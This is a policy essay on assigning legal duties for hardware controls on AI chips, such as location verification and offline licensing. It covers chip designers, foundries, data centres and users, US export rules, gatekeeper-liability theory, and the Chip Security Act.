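# Who should bear the legal duties for hardware controls on AI chips

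## What hardware controls are and who handles an AI chip

Hardware controls on AI chips are technical features, or physical checks, that report or limit where a chip is and how it is used. They apply to high-end data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100, which companies connect by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Governments care about these chips partly because a seller can refuse to supply a physical object, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that computing power is easy to measure, and that large-scale use takes so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such chips made up less than 0.00025% of all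 chips produced as of 2023, so a well-drafted rule can exclude the chips in phones, cars and laptops.

US rules have mainly controlled AI chips at the point of sale or shipment, when certain exports need a government licence. Exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it is abroad, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hardware controls are one proposed remedy, and a law that requires them has to name who will implement them. The sensible choices depend on what each company in the supply chain can see and what it can still change.

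### From design to rented hour

An H100 begins at Nvidia as a set of files that describe its circuits, together with firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Nvidia owns the design and knows better than anyone what the chip can do. Only Nvidia can add a new circuit, such as a block that stores a secret key unique to each chip, and it must do so before manufacture. After the sale, it can still change firmware and driver software, but only if the new owner installs the update. According to CNAS, some chip companies can also switch off certain chip features remotely through "operating licenses".

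Next, a foundry, in this case TSMC of Taiwan, builds the circuits on silicon wafers. US rules call it a "front-end fabricator". The foundry works to order and sells the result to the designer. It has the layout file and knows the area of each die (the piece of silicon that becomes a chip), so it can estimate the number of transistors. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, set out two ways to do this in the Federal Register (2025): multiply the area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, or run standard design software on the layout file. Speed is harder to determine from a layout, so the foundry relies on the designer's datasheet for it. The foundry can refuse an order, but it has little say over what the chip contains, and none once the wafers have left.

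A packaging company then cuts up the wafers, mounts the dies in a protective package, often next to memory, and tests the result. Some foundries do this themselves. The packager usually works on goods that belong to the designer. It knows how many dies went into each package and whether high-bandwidth memory sits beside them, which a foundry that made only one of the dies may not know. The circuits can no longer change, but testing is a natural point to write an identity number or a permanent setting into the chip.

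The designer's ownership of the finished chip usually ends at server assembly. The server maker buys chips, mounts them on boards and adds processors, network cards and management software. It cannot alter the chip, but it can add controls around it and record which serial numbers went to which customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip subject to US export rules remains subject to them after someone installs it in a foreign-made server.

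Distributors and resellers may own the servers for a few weeks, or only broker the deal. They see a buyer's name, an address and whatever documents they ask for, and the only control they have is to refuse the sale. Diversion often starts at this stage, with a shipment that looks legitimate. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators can take years to expose one and put it on the US blacklist, known as the Entity List.

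"Exporter" is a legal role, not a stage in this chain. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of items out of the country. The exporter may be the designer, a server maker or a reseller.

The servers end up in a data centre, where the "operator" may be several companies. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme it has since rescinded, allowed for different parties to own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Between them, these parties can observe more about how the chips are used than anyone earlier in the supply chain. Cloud providers already log the type of chip, hours used, network layout, power draw and data traffic for billing and fraud detection.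 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The operator can also cut off a customer, sell the servers, skip a firmware update or physically open the hardware.

The last party is the customer, who rents time on the chip, owns none of the hardware and may be on another continent. The customer chooses the program and knows its purpose. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity this way, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies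 that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the sudden rise of South-East Asian countries among the top importers. BIS acted against the trade in November 2026 and now maintains that its 2023 rules had already prohibited it.

Nvidia can therefore build almost anything into a chip but sees little of how it is later used. Cloud providers see a good deal of that use, but they can't change the silicon. Most of the difficulty in assigning duties comes from this split between power over the chip and knowledge of its use.

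### Four kinds of hardware control

Some controls report a chip's location, identity or condition. The leading example is location verification, in which a chip responds to signals from servers at known places and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be. This can show, for example, that a chip is not in China, without revealing its exact position or what it is computing. CNAS judged in 2024 that a country-level version could go ahead immediately. Reports on identity and condition are already in commercial use. Google, for instance, remotely checks that the chips in its own data centres have not been compromised.

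Other controls limit what the hardware will do. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data very fast, so capping how many can communicate at full speed would restrict the size of a training run and leave each chip useful for smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links between chips as one way to enforce such a cap. The cap is still a proposal for AI chips, but consumer devices have long had similar limits. An iPhone's security hardware, for instance, stops the owner from installing unauthorised applications.

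The third kind of control makes the chip depend on continuing permission. Under "offline licensing", the chip needs a valid digital licence to run and uses it up as it computes, like a prepaid electricity meter. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until someone issues another. No AI chip works this way yet, but some of the parts exist. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for enforcement against a hostile owner, because engineers built them for debugging and anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full metering system, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

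Physical checks require no new chip hardware. Inspectors already visit sites, count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. The law sometimes secures access in advance. Under the January 2025 text in the Federal Register, for example, a chip designer or packaging company that wanted approved status had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. But as the Malaysian case shows, an inspection proves only where the chips were on the day of the visit. Remote checks can help, since electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

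His paper rates 20 mechanisms. Those ready for use, such as billing records, mostly depend on a cooperative operator, while those intended to work against an uncooperative owner, including on-chip metering and enforcement built into the hardware, still need research. CNAS notes that the security features already on sale were generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A statute requiring such resistance today would require something that nobody sells for AI chips.

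### The minimum of US export law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that determine which exports of goods, software and technology need government permission. They also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate a sale between two firms in Kuala Lumpur. A licence is BIS's permission for such a transaction. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

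The rules classify advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 a licence was required for about 40 countries, and for any destination in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". That group lists the states under a US arms embargo, including China.

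BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), widened this and has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients that have US headquarters or a US parent, subject to monthly reports. It also created a licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other D:5 companies. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the term. BIS can still grant a licence where one is required. It decides on applications under a published review policy, parts of which it changed in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

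Several of these duties apply only to a party with "knowledge", which has a broader meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. BIS includes "awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and infers that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A reseller who suspects that a buyer is a front for a Chinese company therefore does not escape these duties by asking no questions. In July 2025 BIS and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) observes that the BIS part of the resolution was based on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew.

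### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Federal Register is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on a datasheet. Multiplying by bit length puts different levels of precision on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If a chip's score varies with precision, the highest counts, and the scores of all processing units on the chip are added together.

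Nvidia's H100, in the version for large servers, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800 TPP

The figure is for "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for "sparse" ones, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS disregards it. A chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090 at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size: a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS adopted density in October 2023 to replace a test based on the speed of a chip's connections, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* records. Chips below 4,800 are exempt from both tests if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

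TPP can also be added up across machines. For the restricted customers, the data-centre requirement of November 2026 begins above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s by the arithmetic above. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. TPP is a theoretical maximum, so it doesn't measure what a chip is doing. The designer can calculate a chip's TPP before any are made, but only the data centre can work out how much TPP a particular customer is renting.

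### Who must act, what they must do, and what makes them do it

People who argue about hardware controls often fail to separate these matters. For example, "Nvidia should have to track its chips" doesn't specify whether Nvidia must build a location feature, operate it, or report the results to BIS, nor what happens if Nvidia declines.

The same control can be mandatory or voluntary. Congress could require location verification by statute. BIS could make it a condition of an export licence, or encourage it by exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions, as CNAS recommends. A company could also adopt it for its own reasons. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service, so Nvidia might want a way to enforce those terms.

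The November 2026 rule puts duties on the exporter at the time of sale and on the data centre afterwards. Federal law requires them to check customers and obtain a licence. A location-check mandate would start with the chip designer, but it would also need to cover the data centre. If the law required Nvidia to build in the check but did not require the data centre to keep it running, an operator with something to hide could leave it switched off.

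## Placing the duty on a few manufacturers or on all users

A law on hardware controls could put most of the duties on the few companies that design and make AI chips, or it could regulate everyone who uses them. Lawmakers have faced a similar choice over false company accounts, where the state can punish the company that published them and also the accountant who approved them. Legal scholars call the accountant a gatekeeper because the company needs a signature that the accountant can refuse. Two ideas from law and economics help lawmakers decide when to place duties on a gatekeeper.

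### Gatekeepers and cheapest avoiders

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but could prevent. His examples include lawyers whose clients commit fraud and proposals to penalise employers who hire illegal immigrants. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for a gatekeeper duty:

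- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who have to put up with suspicion and delay.

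The other idea comes from Guido Calabresi, who in 1970 considered accidents that any one of several people could have prevented. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger's (1998) survey of liability rules, he argued that the court should put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, whether injurer, victim or third party. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange this among themselves. But Nvidia, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and the people whom a misused AI model might harm will never negotiate a contract with one another, so the cost has to be assigned by law.

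Calabresi's test works when one party's care is enough. Many hardware controls need care from two. If x is the designer's level of care and y is the data centre's, the aim is to minimise

c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y)

where c is the cost of taking care and d is the expected harm. Each party should add precautions until the next one costs as much as the harm it prevents, assuming that the other does its part. For such controls, location verification among them, it makes more sense to look for the cheapest avoider of each task than of the whole problem. The designer can add a circuit most cheaply, and the data centre can most cheaply ask a tenant what the computing is for. The tenant can avoid misuse just by refraining from it.

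### How each party fares

Kraakman's case for gatekeepers starts from the problem that ordinary penalties fail to deter some misconduct. Part of the chip market has this problem. A shell company in Malaysia has few assets to seize, and a laboratory in Beijing can ignore a US court. Microsoft, by contrast, has a great deal to lose, so a direct penalty would probably deter it. Gatekeepers are therefore most needed to control small and foreign users, who own a minority of the chips.

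Almost none of the parties has a strong private incentive to enforce the controls. A designer earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or resells it. Nvidia may want to enforce its terms of service, but it wants to make the sale more. A data centre operator charges by the hour, so it has little reason to turn a customer away. But it already watches for fraud and unpaid bills, so screening for barred customers adds less to its costs than it would for a company with no such checks. A user who plans to break a rule has no incentive to prevent the violation.

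Reliability is a harder condition to meet. A designer can refuse to sell, but the buyer may find the same chip second-hand or buy from a rival. A data centre can cut a customer off within minutes, but the customer can then rent elsewhere, so a duty on operators works only if it covers nearly every provider large enough to matter. Individual users cannot meet the condition because they have nothing to withhold from other users, so a rule addressed to them is ordinary direct enforcement.

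The designer can detect some violations cheaply, but not others. It knows its first buyer and can check the name against a blacklist for very little money. Detecting misuse of the chips costs a data centre much less than it costs the designer, because the data centre already keeps the logs. The user already knows what the chips are being used for, but the regulator still has to find out.

Kraakman's three roles for a gatekeeper, which Zittrain also describes, match this division fairly closely. A "bouncer" turns away people who fail a simple test, which a designer can do with a blacklist. A "chaperone" has a long relationship with the client and can monitor more complicated behaviour, so the role suits a data centre. A "whistleblower" only reports suspicions to the authorities, which any company in the chain could do.

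Unlike an accountant, a chip designer can also change the product so that certain conduct becomes difficult for every owner. Zittrain calls this technological gatekeeping and separates it from the kind Kraakman studied. He predicted in 2006 that as online services became harder to hold responsible, regulators would ask software developers to write programs that could be recalled or modified after users had obtained them. Proposals for remotely controlled AI chips apply the same approach to hardware. A built-in control avoids some of the weaknesses of human gatekeepers, such as the wish to please a client. But it can't exercise judgment, so it treats a hospital and a smuggler identically unless someone outside the chip tells them apart.

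### The case for manufacturers

A duty on chip designers would cover very few companies. The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of flagship AI chips from six designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Huawei and Cambricon are Chinese, so a US statute would in practice bind the other four.

Fabrication is concentrated too. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at 7.1% and China's SMIC third. These shares include contract work on all kinds of chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that few companies supply the memory or the lithography machines. The industry is growing quickly without becoming much less concentrated. TrendForce's *Global Foundry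 Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the ten largest foundries' combined revenue rose 11.5% in a single quarter, partly because of demand for AI processors. However, SMIC was closing in on Samsung, and a US duty on foundries becomes less useful if more work moves to companies that US law can't easily reach.

Packaging companies present a similar difficulty. Zeng (2026), writing for the research firm IDC, estimates that companies based in Taiwan and China have more than 70% of the world market for outsourced packaging and testing. Supervising a few firms is cheaper than supervising many, but the supervising government also needs some power over them.

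Every new AI chip has to pass through one of a few manufacturers, so a regulator can count it there. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A new manufacturing method could let many more factories make AI chips, but he thinks this is unlikely soon because chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

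The designer also needs to do the engineering only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a location feature costs $200 million to develop and goes into 4 million chips. That is $50 a chip, or about 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 processor. If thousands of data centres had to add their own equipment, they would pay for design, installation and testing many times over, and the equipment would vary from site to site.

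### The argument that chip rules need not mean mass surveillance

Scott Alexander gives the best-known version of the argument from small numbers in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Both governments would need to know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could secretly break the deal. Critics had called this a "global panopticon".

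Alexander replies that the plan would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against cyber-attack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they said they were. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either government halt the chips' work at any time. If that software is not ready, cruder kill switches would be enough for a while.

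He then distinguishes two ways regulation can do harm. It can damage the thing it regulates. Here he expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year anyway. Its enforcement can also reduce liberty more widely, as drug prohibition led to no-knock raids and street searches. He sees no reason to expect this from paperwork for chip factories and large cloud companies.

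His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The US government registers and inspects the factories that make them and the pharmacies that sell them. The system annoys doctors and patients a good deal, and he concedes that it sometimes causes crippling shortages, but it hasn't produced a dictatorship. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He expects the chip industry's regulatory burden to rise from about average among US industries to around the 95th percentile, though this is a guess. His first estimate was a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

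He also admits that Plan A would impose burdens beyond paperwork. It would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it might tax or redesign consumer hardware if production grew to about twice its current level.

The argument is a convincing answer to the charge that a chip law must involve watching everybody's laptop, but it gives less support to regulating manufacturers alone. Plan A relies heavily on data centres, which would have to register, secure their buildings and disclose what they train. In the medicines comparison, American drug regulators evidently didn't think supervising the factories was enough either. By Alexander's own description, pharmacies enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system does keep records on individual patients.

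One Astral Codex Ten reader worried that a rule covering a few thousand companies this year could cover many private owners in ten years unless its threshold rises. High-end server hardware gets cheaper as it ages, and hobbyists buy it to use at home.

### What manufacturers cannot do

The most serious problem is that the designer knows little about how buyers use its chips. If Congress made Nvidia legally responsible for unlawful uses, Nvidia could require its chips to send back detailed usage data. But that would reveal customers' work to Nvidia, and some of those customers, such as Google and Amazon, compete with it by designing their own AI chips.

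The designer also loses much of its influence over a chip once it sells it, and some chips are never sold. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of the chips it designs for itself. A duty that begins when a chip is sold would miss much of that hardware. A duty on the designer would cover it, but Google would then be enforcing the controls on itself.

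Even when a chip designer can see what its customers are doing, its dependence on their money creates a conflict of interest. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) counts financial dependence among the well-recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability, since law firms, banks and accountants have to monitor the clients who pay them. He adds that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to stop wrongdoing. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, or a tenth or more each on average. A compliance officer would therefore have to be very sure of the evidence before investigating one of them.

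Manufacturers might also be too strict. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that online gatekeepers would overreact if the law held them liable regardless of fault. A chip designer under the same rule could reduce its risk only by selling less, and it would probably start with the buyers who bring in the least revenue relative to the work of checking them. Universities and small companies in countries seen as risky would lose access even if they had done nothing wrong.

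A mistake in a chip design goes into every unit. Suppose a location check on all AI chips wrongly reported 0.1% of them as missing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the error would affect hardware equal to about 20,000 of them. Somebody would have to investigate the false alarms if the control only sent reports, and customers would lose their computing if it shut the chips down. A security flaw would be worse, because an attacker who found a way past the control on one chip could try the same method on all the others.

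### What regulating users would involve

A rule for users holds the wrongdoer responsible. It also leaves honest buyers alone, at least in principle, and lets the law consider purpose. People can use the same chips to design a vaccine or a pathogen, and the user knows which one they intend. Direct liability is the normal way to deal with misconduct, and Tuch argues that anyone who wants to add gatekeepers must show that the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks this is very hard to prove.

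The size of the task depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while running the finished model takes only a few. A government worried about training can therefore concentrate on large clusters, which have few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For this purpose, the contrast between a few manufacturers and many users is exaggerated, because the big data centre owners are about as easy to count as the chip designers.

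The other 29% matters much more if the concern is somebody running a dangerous model, because a single server with eight chips might be enough to run one. Of a total equivalent to 20 million H100s, 29% is 5.8 million, enough to fill 725,000 such servers. No inspectorate could visit them all, and counting server owners leaves out the customers who rent them.

Watching at that scale would also be intrusive. To check a user's purpose, an inspector has to examine programs, data or conversations, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets, and recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules. The exemption would protect most users, but it would also leave out violations that people can commit with a small cluster.

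Some users would evade oversight. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards informal channels and foreign providers. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns chatbots at work, so it provides little evidence about illegal training runs, but it does suggest that a well-known ban can still be widely ignored.

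In a similar case from copyright law, the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 allowed US prosecutors to charge individuals who deliberately shared copyrighted works online, even if they made no money from it. Zittrain reports that without a matching increase in funding and priority for enforcement, the law failed to bring copying back down to its pre-internet level. Prosecutors could charge very few of the millions of potential defendants.

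### An invented example with 200 inspections

An example with invented figures shows how much the number of inspection targets matters. A regulator can make 200 inspections a year, and the industry has 5 chip designers and 20,000 users. Breaking the rule is worth $1 million to whoever does it. An inspection always uncovers a violation if the premises contain evidence of it.

Suppose first that the rule requires designers to build a control into their chips. The regulator can visit each one many times:

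200 ÷ 5 = 40 inspections per designer per year

Detection is certain, so a fine only has to exceed the gain from a violation to make the violation unprofitable, and it never has to be a large multiple of that gain. If the gain is $1 million, any fine above $1 million is enough. If leaving out the control would save a designer $500 million, the fine has to exceed $500 million.

Now suppose that the rule applies to users, and the regulator picks them at random:

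200 ÷ 20,000 = 1% chance of inspection per year

$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

If a user gains $1 million from a violation and has a 1% chance of being caught, the fine has to be $100 million, a hundred times the gain. Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the same formula to court damages: if only half the victims sue, the court should double the award. They also point out that a wrongdoer takes too little care when the harm exceeds its wealth. A user with $20 million in assets can't pay a $100 million fine, so its expected loss is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, which is less than the $1 million it gains.

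Designers look like a much better target when an inspector can find the violation at the designer's premises, as assumed so far. The result changes if the rule forbids a certain kind of AI training, which only users can carry out. Forty visits a year to a designer will then uncover a violation only if the designer's records contain some sign of it. If inspectors can find one violation in 200 from those records, a guilty user faces a 0.5% chance of detection, and the necessary fine rises to $200 million. If they can find none, no fine is large enough. Inspecting designers works better than inspecting users at random only if inspectors can find more than one violation in a hundred from the designers' records.

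The regulator could fine the designers for their customers' violations. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 users break the rule, the regulator eventually discovers them all, and the designers pay $1 million for each. The fines total $200 million, or $10,000 per user. Since the designers can't tell which users break the rule, they add $10,000 to everyone's price. Violators pay the same increase as other users, so the fines give them no reason to stop.

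A combination does much better. The regulator spends 10 inspections on the designers, two for each, to make sure that they have built a working control. This leaves 190 for users. Suppose the control flags 400 users as suspicious, and these include 80% of the violators:

190 ÷ 400 × 0.8 = 38% chance of detection

$1 million ÷ 0.38 = about $2.6 million

Many companies could pay a fine of this size. Violators will learn to avoid the signals that attract attention. But even if the control flagged only 10% of them, the chance of detection would still be 4.75% and the necessary fine about $21 million, provided that violators couldn't tell in advance whether the control would flag them. So even a poor control on the chip can make inspections of users several times more effective.

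### Layered duties

Lawmakers can build this combination into the law itself. Under layered duties, the law binds the manufacturer and requires it to bind its buyers by contract. The buyers may have to do the same with their own customers. Each company supervises its customers, and the regulator deals mainly with the few companies at the top of the supply chain.

The United States already places such duties on chipmakers for some sales. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander describes rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to investigate their customers much as a bank would, show that those customers investigate their own customers, and certify the physical security of their customers' customers. He points out that hardly anyone who attacked Plan A had complained about these rules. The rules came with a policy of allowing certain chip sales to China, however, so a chipmaker can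 avoid them by forgoing those sales, which it could not do under a general mandate.

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how companies in other industries carry out such duties. Their contracts let them inspect the other party, and they must pressure or punish it if they find a violation. This gives a regulator with a small budget far more reach. Van Loo also warns that a badly designed scheme creates "unaccountable authority". If a government agency cuts off a cloud customer, the customer may be able to appeal or go to court. If Nvidia tells a data centre to do it, the customer's only recourse may be a contract, possibly one to which it isn't a party.

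The work of several gatekeepers may also overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, as Tuch observes of large financial deals. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, criticises earlier scholarship for assuming that a single gatekeeper acts on each transaction. In the chip trade, a designer may assume that the reseller checked the buyer, while the reseller assumes that a buyer with a contract from the designer is trustworthy.

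Splitting the penalty between them doesn't solve this. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that if each party pays a fixed share of the harm, each takes too little care, because it bears the whole cost of a precaution but receives only part of the benefit. If a designer pays 40% of the damage from a diverted chip, it will reject a $50 precaution that prevents $100 of harm, because it would save only $40. It works better for the law to set a standard for each company and hold it fully responsible for falling short. For instance, the designer might have to deliver a working location check, and the data centre might have to keep it on and answer its queries. If a court sets those standards at the right level, each company has good reason to meet its own and can expect the others to do the same.

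A company that has met even a well-chosen standard no longer pays for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to consider whether it should do less business. A reseller that completes every required check may keep selling into a market where it knows that checks often fail. Strict liability, which makes a company pay regardless of how careful it was, would discourage those sales. But it works only if the company can afford to pay, and if the company can't observe the violation, strict liability becomes a flat charge on all customers, as in the example above.

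The rules also need to avoid penalising companies for monitoring their customers. In 1991 a US court found CompuServe, an early online service, not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it regarded the company as a passive distributor with no reason to know the contents. In 1995 another US court treated Prodigy, also an online service, as a publisher with greater responsibility for what its users wrote, because Prodigy had tried to screen their messages. As Zittrain recounts, the second court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. A data centre would have the same incentive if monitoring its customers exposed it to penalties that a competitor could avoid by monitoring less.

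A duty to report suspicions is one way around this. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on money-laundering rules, in which gatekeepers must report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator and receive immunity if they go on acting in good faith. Because suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, a company would find it harder to claim that it never knew enough to act. Tuch worries about the immunity. If it is broad, a data centre could report a suspicious customer and then become less vigilant while still collecting rent. If it is narrow, reporting is risky for the data centre, because the report could be used as evidence that it had seen warning signs and should have investigated further.

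He supports the proposal despite this, and suggests that gatekeepers share information with one another as well as with the regulator. Companies in the chip trade have good reason to do this, because each sees so little. A designer may notice that a group of chips has stopped responding to location checks, which could be a network fault. The reseller may remember that the buyer was vague about its data centre, which is common enough. Neither company has much to report alone, but the two facts together would justify an inspection.

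## Writing a duty for chip designers

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that comes closest to making such location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the nearly identical U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* a week later. The Lobby News reports in *Chip Security Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Huizenga then offered new versions on 17 and 28 June as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. He had drafted a similar amendment to the previous year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, in August 2025.

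By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill. The negotiators had not yet released that bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but other parts of this one were still in dispute. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes an attempt by twelve senators to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

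Eastland's sources said the Act had changed very little. Eastland describes it as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the 28 June version much better than the original bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is therefore a good guide to what companies will probably have to do. Some details may differ because the Act was also part of the Senate's defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November.

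### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

The original bills would have required a specific feature within six months. The June amendment lets the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, choose among methods and gives it a year to impose them.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of 28 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on every covered chip before export | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
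| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | Report to Congress at 210 days, proposed rule at 270 days, final rule at one year |
| Who reports to BIS | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Left to the final rule |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern, if the final rule includes reporting |
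| Who must supply information for BIS's records | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
| Later requirements | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any further mechanism it finds appropriate | Study within two years, with annual updates for three more; Commerce may then require further mechanisms |
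| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement on grounds that include US competitiveness |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

The 2025 wording in practice put the duty on chip designers, although it named no company. A reseller in Singapore can't write firmware for an Nvidia chip, so exporters would have depended on Nvidia to supply the location feature. Under the June wording, Commerce could accept an inspection of the data centre instead, so Nvidia might not have to change its chips.

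Commerce also gained more control over how far the requirement goes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, under which Commerce had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By 28 June the wording had become "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report to Congress. If the report recommended only inspections, the Act would require nothing more.

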